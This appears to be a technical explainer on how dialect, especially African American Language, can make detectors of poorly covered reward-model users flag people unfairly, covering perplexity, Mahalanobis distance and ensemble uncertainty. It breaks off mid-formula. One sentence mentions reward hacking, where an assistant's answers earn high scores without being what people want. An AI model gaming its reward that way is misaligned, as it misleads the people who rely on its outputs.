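# Dialect and language variety as a confound in flagging users whom a reward model covers poorly

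## How a detector decides that a reward model does not cover a user

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to a prompt by predicting how much people will prefer them. AI developers train reward models on choices that a limited group of people made between pairs of answers, then use the scores to steer what an assistant writes. The scores are misleading for users who want things that this group did not want. A detector is a procedure meant to find such users from their messages or choices. The signals it can use also vary with language variety, which means any form of language that a community shares: a standard language, a dialect, second-language English, writing that mixes languages, or another language altogether.

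Suppose two hypothetical tenants ask an assistant the same question. One writes in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools and institutions treat as the norm: "My landlord regularly charges me late fees even when I pay on time. Is he allowed to do that?" The other writes in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and sound system that many Black people in North America speak: "My landlord be charging me late fees even when I pay on time. He allowed to do that?" AAL speakers use *be* to mark a habitual action and can leave out *is*, so the two messages mean the same thing. Both tenants want a short answer that names the relevant law, and they would choose the same answer from any pair. A detector that scores how unusual a message looks may still give the AAL message a higher score and flag only its writer. The parts of this example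 correspond to methods that researchers have built and tested separately.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Training starts from a prompt *x* and two answers, A and B, of which a person picks the better one. The reward model *r* gives each answer a number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

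Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Training lowers a loss, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *One Adapts to Any* as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer, summed over all comparisons. In this example, a person who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, while a person who picks B adds 1.31 and so has a stronger effect on the scores.

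The formula for predicting a choice uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that scores of 100 and 50 fit a set of choices exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. A low raw score on a person's conversations is therefore weak evidence about whether the model predicts that person's choices.

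The formula also has no term for who is choosing. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators prefer a detailed answer and 20 prefer a brief one. The best-fitting reward difference is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, so the model gives every user a 0.8 probability of preferring the detailed answer. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares this practice to assuming a single user with the population's average preference. The assumption does little harm when the raters resemble the eventual users and agree with one another, but neither condition is guaranteed.

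### What poor coverage means

A reward model covers a user poorly when the user's preferences differ from those of the people whose comparisons trained it, so that its predictions for that user are unreliable. How the user writes is not part of this definition.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured the effect on user populations constructed so that some preferences were rare. On the Personal-LLM benchmark, they defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support in the population. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 87.88% of the majority's choices correctly and 56.67% of the minority's. On a second dataset, DSP, three minority preference types each made up 5% of users, and accuracy was 31.47% for them and 78.76% for the majority. Guessing would give 50%, so a model at 31% is consistently wrong, because it applies the majority's preferences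 to people who hold the opposite ones. These figures show how bad coverage can get when preferences conflict this sharply, but not how many real users are in that position.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of answers that human raters judged to be of similarly high general quality. The answers in each pair differed mainly in whether they met one user's stated criteria. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly in 75.94% of cases in its strongest subject area. The main tests withheld the user's profile from the models, so this success must come from overlap between one person's wishes and what people want in general. Many users with particular wishes are therefore partly covered, and coverage is better treated as a matter of degree.

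Knowing where a reward model's coverage ends is useful because the assistant could then ask the user more questions, hand a sensitive decision to a person, or adapt the reward model, and its developer could recruit more annotators with similar preferences. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) suggests that an assistant whose prediction rests mainly on a population-wide assumption might ask about a general preference, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If the general preference is already known and only the situation is unclear, the assistant would ask about the situation. More questions do not always help, since some people's choices vary by nature and more data will not remove that variation.

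### From messages to a flag

A detector scores each message or choice, combines the scores for each user, and triggers some action when the combined score is above a threshold.

In the scoring step, a detector that uses a person's choices between answers can score each choice by the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer, the same quantity that training minimizes. For a user whose four chosen answers had probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, the scores are 0.22, 0.36, 1.20 and 0.51, and their average is 0.57. A second user, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, averages 1.06. A model that gave every answer a probability of one half would average 0.69. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags only the second user. Detectors need the combining step because, with only four choices, either result could be luck.

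Averaging a user's message scores reduces the random error of single messages, but it does not remove the effect of a trait that runs through all of them, and dialect can be such a trait. Suppose that the reward model covers every user in a group well, that message scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, that writing in AAL adds 0.5 to each score, and that the threshold is 0.4. After one message, the detector wrongly flags about 34% of SAE writers and 54% of AAL writers. After 25 independent messages, the standard deviation of a user's average falls to 0.2, and the detector wrongly flags about 2% of SAE writers and 69% of AAL writers. These numbers are hypothetical, but the mechanism is general, because a longer history reduces random error and not systematic error.

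### Four signals

The score can come from any of four signals, and they do not need the same things from the user.

A detector can measure how much a user's message differs from the training data, for instance by its perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. This signal needs only the user's messages, so it is easy to compute and available from the first sentence. It is also the signal least closely tied to preferences, since a person can phrase a common wish in an uncommon way.

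**Uncertainty of the reward model.** One common method trains several copies of the model's final layers on the same comparisons and measures how much their scores differ. If three copies score an answer 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, the reward estimate is the mean, 1.2, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation, 0.8. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, places an interval around each answer's reward and counts a prediction as confident only when the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Researchers use this uncertainty to choose which comparisons people label next, or to filter or penalize doubtful rewards in training. Using it to judge whether the model covers a person also requires averaging it over everything that person wrote.

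**Disagreement between a user's choices and the model's predictions** is the signal that comes closest to the definition of poor coverage, because it checks the predictions against what the user preferred. It needs feedback that most users never give. Cai and colleagues use a version of it during training to identify hard-to-learn users by their loss and give them more weight. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) count a user as "collapsed" when the correlation between predicted and true reward is below 0.1. On a product-review task with only 20 users, five (25%) collapsed under reward models trained separately for each person, and none did under a single model trained on everyone. Zhang and He approximated true reward by measuring how many words and phrases a generated text shared with one the user had written. For a user who writes in AAL, this measure would presumably reward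 answers for being in AAL as well as for having the right content.

Companies that collect preference data monitor their annotators and may give a low quality rating to a person whose choices look inconsistent or differ from those of others. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that such ratings are hard to get right because annotators differ from one another and no correct label exists to check a preference against. It also cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, so some monitoring is needed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue for filtering because inconsistent answers may express no real preference. Ratings based on deviation from the majority, however, do not distinguish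 carelessness from a minority view.

### Representing a user from a few comparisons

Personalized reward models try to improve coverage by giving the formula the missing term for the user. A widespread design learns a small set of base reward functions that everyone shares, one of which might favour brevity and another formality, and computes each person's reward as a weighted sum of them:

*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵤ,₁ φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ᵤ,ₖ φₖ(*x*, *y*)

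Here *y* is an answer, the φ terms are the shared functions, and the weights *w* belong to user *u*. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the system estimates only the weights. In a related design by Poddar and colleagues, a neural network called the encoder takes a user's answered comparisons and returns a probability distribution over short lists of numbers that represent the user's tastes. They tested it on simulated users who wanted either helpful or honest answers, and kept only pairs on which the two kinds of user disagreed. An ordinary reward model scored 49.84%, no better than chance, and the personalized one scored 74.75%. They compare the setup to a short survey of two to eight questions. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also starts from preference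 patterns in the population and updates its estimate of a new user after each answer.

How well this generalizes depends on who the new user is. *CoPL* (2025) adapts to new users from 8 or 16 annotated pairs, but its test users were spread evenly over the preference groups in its data, so most had preferences already seen in training. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) used a harder test, with users whose behaviour was absent from training. Its system had 30 queries to adapt, and the tasks were simulated control tasks far simpler than conversation.

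Personalized reward models can still cover some users poorly. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Poddar and colleagues' method reached 50.33% on the Personal-LLM minority, below the ordinary model. A stronger personalized baseline reached 70.33% on the minority and 89.29% on the majority. Kang (2026) offers a theoretical reason in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. He proves that personalization learns at the best possible rate only if the users' preferences together span every direction of reward that could change which answer ranks first. His theorems assume a fixed set of users, but a natural inference, which he does not prove, is that a newcomer who cares about something on which no earlier user differed will be hard to represent with weights over the existing functions.

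### The nearest published methods

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no published method that flags whole users because a reward model covers them poorly, and no study that runs such a detector across dialects. The evidence on dialect therefore concerns the detector's components, and any claim about a complete detector is partly inference.

The closest component to such a detector is the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon, et al., 2026). It estimates a user's preferences, with a variance, from a small set of the user's prompts, each paired with the answer the user chose and the one they rejected. Lee and colleagues use the estimate to personalize rewards. A developer could build a detector by setting a threshold on the variance.

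Each comparison *i* contributes its own variance σᵢ², and the user's variance is 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²). If a user makes eight comparisons and each has a variance of 1, the user's variance is 0.125 even if the choices conflict, because the formula contains only the variances. A user with rare preferences and a long history can therefore look well understood. The encoder's input is a language model's internal representation of the prompt joined to each answer, so it includes the user's wording as well as the choices. Lee and colleagues do not test whether the variance changes when the wording changes dialect and the choices stay fixed.

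An older, similar kind of detector exists for recommender systems. *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) describes "grey sheep", users who resemble too few others for the system to recommend anything reliably, and names clustering as an effective way to identify them. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) reports on one such method, which finds these users by clustering and then bases their recommendations on their own profiles. A recommender that compares people by their ratings of songs or films doesn't read their writing, so dialect cannot affect its scores through wording. Dialect can affect a detector for an assistant this way if the detector reads the prompt.

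### Language variety as a confound

A confound is a third factor that is linked to two quantities and can create or distort an association between them. Language variety may be a confound for the detector's score and how well the reward model covers the user. It can raise the score directly, through the wording of the messages. This concern has some empirical support, because researchers have measured lower rewards for AAL text than for SAE text with the same meaning. Language variety may also go along with real differences in preference, because people who share a dialect often share experiences and surroundings. A high average score among AAL writers could therefore reflect wording, preferences or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

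A detector can make two kinds of error. A false flag is a flag on a user whose preferences the reward model covers, like the tenant who wrote in AAL. A missed user is a poorly covered user whom the detector does not flag. Language variety can cause both at once. Zhao and colleagues point out that people with rare preferences need not share a demographic group, so some poorly covered users will write textbook SAE. A detector that relies on how unfamiliar a user's text is will tend to give these users low scores. If its operator raises the threshold to avoid falsely flagging AAL writers, the detector will miss more of the poorly covered users who write in SAE.

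## Why dialect text looks unfamiliar to a language model

The simplest detectors use only the user's messages. They compare each message with a reference collection, such as a model's training text, and give a high score to messages that differ from it. Researchers call such text out-of-distribution. The evidence on dialect is most direct for these detectors, because several research groups have measured how well language models predict the same content in different varieties of English.

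### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a message *x* of *T* tokens, perplexity is

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) )

The expression inside the exponential is the average loss per token, measured in nats. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Dividing by *T* keeps long messages from looking unusual just because they are long.

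A single word can raise a message's perplexity. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to *be* in "My landlord be charging me late fees" and 0.1 to the corresponding word in an SAE version. In a 20-token message, that difference adds 0.23 nats to the average loss and raises the perplexity by 26%.

The second common measure uses the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers with which a model represents a text internally. Mahalanobis distance is the distance between a text's hidden state *h* and the mean μ of the reference texts, scaled by the spread of the reference texts in each direction:

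*D*²(*h*) = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the reference texts vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. If the directions are uncorrelated, *D*² is the sum of the squared distances from the mean in each direction, measured in standard deviations. A small shift therefore adds a lot to *D*² in directions where the reference texts hardly vary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses this distance inside a reward model to catch reward hacking, in which an assistant's answers earn high scores without being what people want. The hacked answers were clear outliers. A developer could apply the same formula to users' prompts.

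### Background and semantic features

Whether such a score should react to dialect depends on what kind of difference dialect is. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which are relevant to the label a classifier has to predict, and background features, which are not. In a film review to be classified as positive or negative, "best" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift. Sending a request for meal vouchers to a system that only learned to book flights is a semantic shift.

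If the semantic features *s* and the background features *b* are independent, the probability of the text is the product of two terms:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*s*) + log *p*(*b*)

Perplexity is a density score, meaning that it estimates how probable the whole text is. It responds to both terms, so an unusual background looks as suspicious as unusual content. A confidence score instead uses the probability that a classifier gives to its most likely label *y*. By Bayes' rule,

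*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*b* | *y*) *p*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*y*)

The background term drops out of the classifier's confidence because it has the same value for every label. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and a review's semantic features have a probability of 0.04 among positive reviews and 0.01 among negative ones. The classifier is then 80% confident that the review is positive. If the reviewer's style becomes a thousand times rarer, the review becomes a thousand times less probable under both labels, so the confidence stays at 80% but the log density falls by 6.9.

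Arora and colleagues tested this on real text by comparing the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, with the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier of similar size. They measured AUROC, the percentage of cases in which a random unfamiliar text gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On a background shift between two collections of film reviews, perplexity scored 97.9 and confidence 66.2. On a semantic shift from five news categories to 36 others, perplexity scored 60.2 and confidence 78.9.

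The background shift that perplexity detected so well barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, which was 93.8% on the familiar reviews and 92.0% on the unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar texts were reviews of businesses, perplexity reached 98.7 and the classifier's accuracy rose slightly, to 94.4%. A detector that used perplexity to decide when to distrust this classifier would have flagged thousands of texts that the classifier handled well, which is the same error as falsely flagging a user.

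Perplexity did not always detect unfamiliar text in the 2021 experiments. It scored 43.9, worse than chance, when the only change was a spelling error in one word, so it may miss a message with one dialect feature but detect a message with many. Its score fell to 19.6 when the unfamiliar texts repeated a phrase five times, because repetition makes text easy to predict. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 110 to 117 million parameters. A classifier about three times as large detected a background shift much better, and Arora and colleagues suspect that it had learned some background features. Confidence scores from large reward models may therefore respond to style more than the derivation implies.

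### How far the division applies to dialect

Dialect is a background feature for the two tenants who asked about late fees, because it gives no information about which answer they would choose, but it would still affect perplexity.

The comparison does not hold when dialect and preference are linked, because the two groups of features are then not independent. Shared experience can link them, and so can a preference about the dialect of the answer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a language model writes in AAL. When a user chooses between an answer in AAL and one in SAE, dialect helps determine the label.

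The cancellation in the confidence formula also requires true probabilities. A reward model has only estimates, and if its training included few conversations in AAL, it may treat dialect as evidence of quality. Measurements of reward scores show that some models do this.

A larger problem is that the semantic shifts in these experiments are visible in the text, while an unusual preference may not be. A third tenant might send exactly the same SAE message as the first but want a long, sympathetic answer about how to talk to the landlord. Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance are identical for the two messages, so no threshold can separate the two tenants. A detector that uses only the input can find a poorly covered user only if unusual preferences come with unusual text.

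Arora and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use out-of-distribution detection to single out demographic groups whose text shows a background shift. An operator who only wanted to find poorly covered users could single out such groups by accident.

### How little AAL the training data contains

Language models learn mostly from text collected from the web. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to estimate the share of documents in African American Language (AAL) across 12 open collections of mainly English text. The share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% in 11 of the collections and was 0.0009% in the other, which contained strictly educational text.

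The true figures may be even lower. Three native AAL speakers read a sample of the documents that the classifier had labelled as AAL in C4, a widely used collection. They found identifiable AAL features in 45% of the documents labelled with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of musicians. However, the count leaves out documents that are mostly in SAE with some AAL, so a model is probably exposed to individual AAL features more than the shares imply.

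Part of the shortage comes from the automatic filters developers use to remove toxic, low-quality or wrong-language text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAL. One filter, a list of blocked words, made every AAL grammatical feature they measured in C4 less common and changed which features were most common. Leaving out *is* or *are*, as in "He allowed to do that?", became much rarer relative to the other features.

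The AAL that remains is also a poor sample of how people write to an assistant. It includes hip hop lyrics and corporate social media posts that imitate AAL. A model can learn some AAL vocabulary from lyrics, but little about how a tenant would ask about late fees.

### Measured differences in perplexity

The most relevant measurements come from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which uses ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. Each problem has an SAE original and a matched AAL version written by AAL speakers. Yang ran both versions through nine base models, which have not been trained as assistants. The models come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and have 1 to 12 billion parameters.

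Every model had a higher loss on the AAL versions. The gap averaged 0.56 nats per token, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high. Across models, the gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats. Within each model, the average gap was more than twice the standard deviation of the gaps across problems. The shift was therefore consistent, so a longer message history does not average it out.

Suppose the loss of SAE messages has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and a detector flags the 5% of them with the highest loss. If AAL wording adds 0.56 nats to the loss of every message, the detector would flag 30% of AAL messages.

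Yang also measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Unlike loss, entropy does not depend on which token actually comes next. In nine models trained to follow instructions, average entropy was higher for the AAL version in 93% of pairs. This suggests that dialect also makes the words around a dialect feature harder to predict.

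For comparison, Yang deliberately damaged the SAE texts. On ReDial, deleting 5% of the characters multiplied the typical perplexity by 1.43, deleting 15% multiplied it by 2.06, and rewriting in AAL multiplied it by 1.65. A fluent AAL message could therefore get about the same perplexity score as an SAE message with many letters missing.

The effect seems to be larger for social media posts. Yang reports a typical ratio of 2.89 for AAL tweets paired with human rewrites in SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on another collection of AAL tweets and found that the AAL text had 2.4 to 5.1 times the perplexity of the SAE versions. But Google's Gemini wrote those SAE versions, and text written by a language model tends to be easy for other language models to predict, so some of that gap may come from the change of author rather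 than the dialect.

In the same experiment, the researchers split each tweet and measured how well the models predicted the second part from the first. An SAE ending had lower perplexity than an AAL ending after an SAE beginning, and in all six models this was also true after an AAL beginning. A detector that reads each message in the context of the conversation would therefore probably not adapt to an AAL writer on its own. In every model, the preference for SAE was strongest with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

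Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to six varieties of English in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They used the program Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions of three tests according to each variety's grammatical rules, then measured perplexity with a model trained on the web collection FineWeb. Deas and colleagues estimate that about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents are in AAL. The table shows the average perplexity of the rewritten questions divided by that of the originals.

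| Variety | SciQ (science exams) | BoolQ (web searches) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Appalachian English | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Southern English | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| African American Language | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Indian English | 10.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Singaporean English | 25.5 | 12.8 | 12.2 |

These ratios are probably larger than they would be in practice. Multi-VALUE deliberately applies uncommon grammatical rules more often than speakers do, to stress-test systems, and few people would write a science question with so many dialect features at once. The ranking of the varieties is more informative than the size of the ratios, and Singaporean English ranked highest on all three tests.

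Genre can affect perplexity more than dialect does. In the original perplexities, the SAE questions in BoolQ, which come from real Google searches, averaged about 399, while the AAL questions in SciQ averaged 241. A detector with a threshold of 300 would flag the typical SAE search query and pass the typical AAL science question. A fair comparison between dialects therefore needs texts of the same genre.

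High perplexity does coincide with less accurate answers for these users. Pan and colleagues found that, of the BoolQ questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly in SAE, it got 5.0% wrong in AAL and 7.7% wrong in Singaporean English. The gap persists in newer models. On ReDial, Yang found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, was 91.1% accurate in SAE and 88.0% accurate in AAL. An operator might therefore want to know which messages have high perplexity. However, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem does not show that a reward model mispredicts the user's preferences, and asking the user about those preferences would not fix the error.

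### What tokenization explains

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may cause these gaps. Tokenizers build their vocabulary from frequent strings in a training collection, so "building" may be one token while "buildin'" is split into three. Yang found that AAL tweets needed more tokens per word than their SAE versions in every tokenizer tested, by 0.07 on average.

Token counts do not explain the differences in perplexity. In texts rewritten by Multi-VALUE, Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than SAE but had the highest perplexities of the five dialects Yang compared, at 3.99 and 4.92 times the SAE level. This is probably because the rewriting rules remove short words and endings that are easy to predict in SAE. Singaporean English, for example, can leave out prepositions, plural endings and forms of *to be*. Removing these shortens the text and leaves tokens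 that are harder to predict on average.

Yang tested whether the tokenizer causes the gaps by feeding nine models the ReDial problems one character at a time. If the way the tokenizer splits AAL words were the cause, the gaps should have shrunk. Entropy was still higher for the AAL version in 93% of pairs, and the accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. But the models were trained on ordinary tokens, so the test removes the tokenizer's effect only at inference. A model trained on characters from the start might still show smaller gaps.

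Tokenization matters more when a user writes in another language. Yang translated the English texts into six languages with Google Translate and found that perplexity often fell. On one collection it was 0.64 times the English level in French and 0.24 times in Khmer, though it rose to 1.38 times in Yoruba. A plausible explanation for Khmer is that tokenizers break its script into many small pieces, most of which are easy to guess from the piece before. Perplexity is an average per token, so these easy guesses lower it. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure how far a text is from SAE. A detector that flags high perplexity could give an Indian English speaker a higher score than someone writing in Khmer, even though the reward model may have been trained on far fewer comparisons in Khmer.

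### High similarity and easy separation

In Yang's measurements, dialect had little effect on the similarity of text embeddings but was easy to detect from a language model's hidden states. Yang used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and compared matched texts by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The similarity between SAE and AAL was 0.92 for tweets and their human rewrites. For texts that Multi-VALUE had rewritten, it was above 0.98 in all five dialects, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. Yang also trained a linear classifier to tell from a language model's hidden state whether a ReDial problem was in SAE or AAL, and it was right at least 99% of the time in all nine models.

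The two results are compatible because cosine similarity combines all directions, while a classifier can rely on the single direction in which the varieties differ. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, because the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04. If rewriting a text in AAL always moves its vector by 0.2 in the same direction, and texts within each variety have a standard deviation of 0.05 in that direction, then the two groups are four standard deviations apart. A classifier with its boundary halfway between them would be right about 98% of the time.

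Mahalanobis distance magnifies the same shift by measuring it in standard deviations. If the reference texts are in SAE, an average AAL text lies 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 standard deviations from the mean in the dialect direction, which adds 4² = 16 to the squared distance. The shift would add only 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared Euclidean distance.

An extra 16 is easier to notice when there are fewer directions. If the data are normally distributed, the squared distance of an ordinary text averages *d*, the number of directions, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). With 10 directions, the standard deviation is 4.5 around an average of 10, so an extra 16 stands out. The embeddings Yang used have 768 directions, which gives an average of 768 and a standard deviation of 39, so an extra 16 in a single message is well within normal variation. Averaging over 25 independent messages reduces the standard deviation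 to 7.8, which makes the same 16 about two standard deviations.

AAL text gets a high score in the example because nearly all the reference texts are in SAE, not because AAL is unusual in itself. If half of the reference texts were in AAL, the mean would lie midway between the two groups and the standard deviation in the dialect direction would grow to about 0.11. The shift would then add 0.8 to the squared distance of an average text in either variety.

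These figures illustrate the geometry and are not measurements of a detector. In real texts, part of the difference between two versions varies from sentence to sentence, and Yang measured the similarities and the classifier's accuracy on different models. The evidence still shows that hidden states contain a strong dialect signal, which a distance score can detect.

A classifier may easily separate texts using information in a model's hidden states that the model does not use. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a linear classifier that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but differences in task format explained the whole result, and the separation had no effect on the model's reasoning. Some evidence suggests that such information does affect behaviour in the case of dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, adding the average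 difference between AAL and SAE to the hidden states made all six models choose AAL continuations more often. A distance detector would react whether or not the model uses the information, because it measures only a text's position.

The signal may be weaker in other languages. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a linear classifier identified which of 26 Arabic varieties a text was in with only 15% to 25% accuracy, compared with about 4% for guessing. That task is harder than Yang's because it has 26 possible answers and the classifier saw one token at a time. Whole languages are easier to tell apart. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that a linear classifier could separate them almost fully in six multilingual models.

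The choice of layer matters too. A model processes text through a series of layers, each with its own hidden state. Yang found that matched texts start out dissimilar, become much more alike in the middle layers and diverge again near the output. The Arabic classifier was also least accurate in the middle layers. A Mahalanobis detector built on those layers might therefore respond less to dialect than one built on the last layer, although nobody appears to have tested this.

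## How language variety enters a reward model's own uncertainty

A reward model's uncertainty about the possible answers to a message seems a better guide to whether it covers a user than perplexity or distance scores, which use only the message's text, but dialect can affect it too. Rewriting a conversation in another dialect can change the rewards of both answers without changing which one the user would choose. An uncertainty measure that uses the rewards themselves includes this change, but the change can cancel out in a measure that uses the difference between them.

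### Too little data and real disagreement

A reward model can be unsure about a choice because its training included too few similar comparisons. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it. It can also be unsure because people really do choose differently, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes that. The variance of a choice is the sum of the two:

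Var(*Y*) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *Y* is 1 if a person chooses answer A and 0 if they choose B, and *p* is the probability of A according to one plausible version of the reward model. The variance and the average E on the right are taken over all plausible versions. The first term is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. If three versions all give A a probability of 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but 0.11 of it is epistemic, and more comparisons could remove that part.

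Neither part measures poor coverage. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 annotators prefer a detailed answer and 20 a brief one. With enough comparisons, every version of the model gives the detailed answer a probability of 0.8, so the epistemic part is close to zero even though the model's prediction is wrong for the 20. The aleatoric part is 0.16 for all 100 people, because it depends on the prompt and the answers, not on who is choosing.

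Epistemic uncertainty rises when a topic, answer or wording is unlike the training comparisons. It can therefore flag some poorly covered users, such as people who ask for things that no annotator asked for. It can also rise for a well-covered user who writes in a dialect that the annotators did not use.

*RewardUQ* assumes that each answer has one fixed true reward and that all randomness lies in people's choices, so any uncertainty about a reward is epistemic. Some developers instead train the model to predict a variance along with each reward. A large variance pulls the predicted probability towards one half. Such a model can represent disagreement about an answer, but it has no information about which side a particular user is on.

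### Offsets between the members of an ensemble

An ensemble is the set of reward-model copies introduced earlier. Its *K* members differ in their random starting values and sometimes in their training data, and its uncertainty about an answer is the standard deviation of their rewards:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = √[ (1/(*K* − 1)) Σₖ (*r*ₖ(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*, *y*))² ]

where *r̄* is the average reward. Since training uses only the difference between two rewards, each member is free to add any constant to both. *RewardUQ* warns that these free constants can make the standard deviation large for no good reason. The two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, and therefore from dialect to dialect.

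Suppose that member *k* adds its own offset *c*ₖ to every reward in an AAL conversation, so that *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = *s*ₖ(*x*, *y*) + *c*ₖ, where *s*ₖ is the reward for the same content in SAE. If the offsets are unrelated to the SAE rewards, then

Var(*r*ₖ) = Var(*s*ₖ) + Var(*c*ₖ)

*r*ₖ(*x*, A) − *r*ₖ(*x*, B) = *s*ₖ(*x*, A) − *s*ₖ(*x*, B)

The offsets add to the variance of the rewards and disappear from the differences. The table gives a hypothetical case with three members.

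| Member | Offset | A in SAE | B in SAE | A in AAL | B in AAL | A minus B, in either variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

For each answer, the standard deviation is 0.1 in SAE and 0.5 in AAL. All three members score A exactly 0.8 higher than B in both varieties, so they agree completely on the choice. But *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as unconfident when the two answers' intervals overlap. With intervals of one standard deviation on each side, A runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and B from 0.1 to 0.3 in SAE, so the prediction is confident. In AAL, A runs from 0.1 to 1.1 and B from −0.7 to 0.3, so the intervals overlap and the same choice counts as unconfident.

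Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty pulls the average of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* includes it for its ensembles and describes it as a step practitioners often overlook. However, the penalty acts only on the training comparisons, so if few of them are in AAL, it probably does little to fix the offsets for AAL.

Offsets cancel only when they are the same for both answers. If A is in AAL and B is in SAE, the differences in the example become 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The members now disagree about the choice, and their disagreement is about dialect. Offsets can also fail to cancel if they grow with the number of dialect features and one answer has more.

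### Bayesian approximations

A Bayesian method can estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state *z*, which represents the prompt and one answer. The method estimates a normal distribution over the weights, centred on the values that fit the training data best. A Laplace approximation sets its width from how sharply the loss rises around those values. The uncertainty of a reward is

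*u*(*x*, *y*) = √(*z*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *z*), where *H* = Σ (*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)ᵀ + λ*I*

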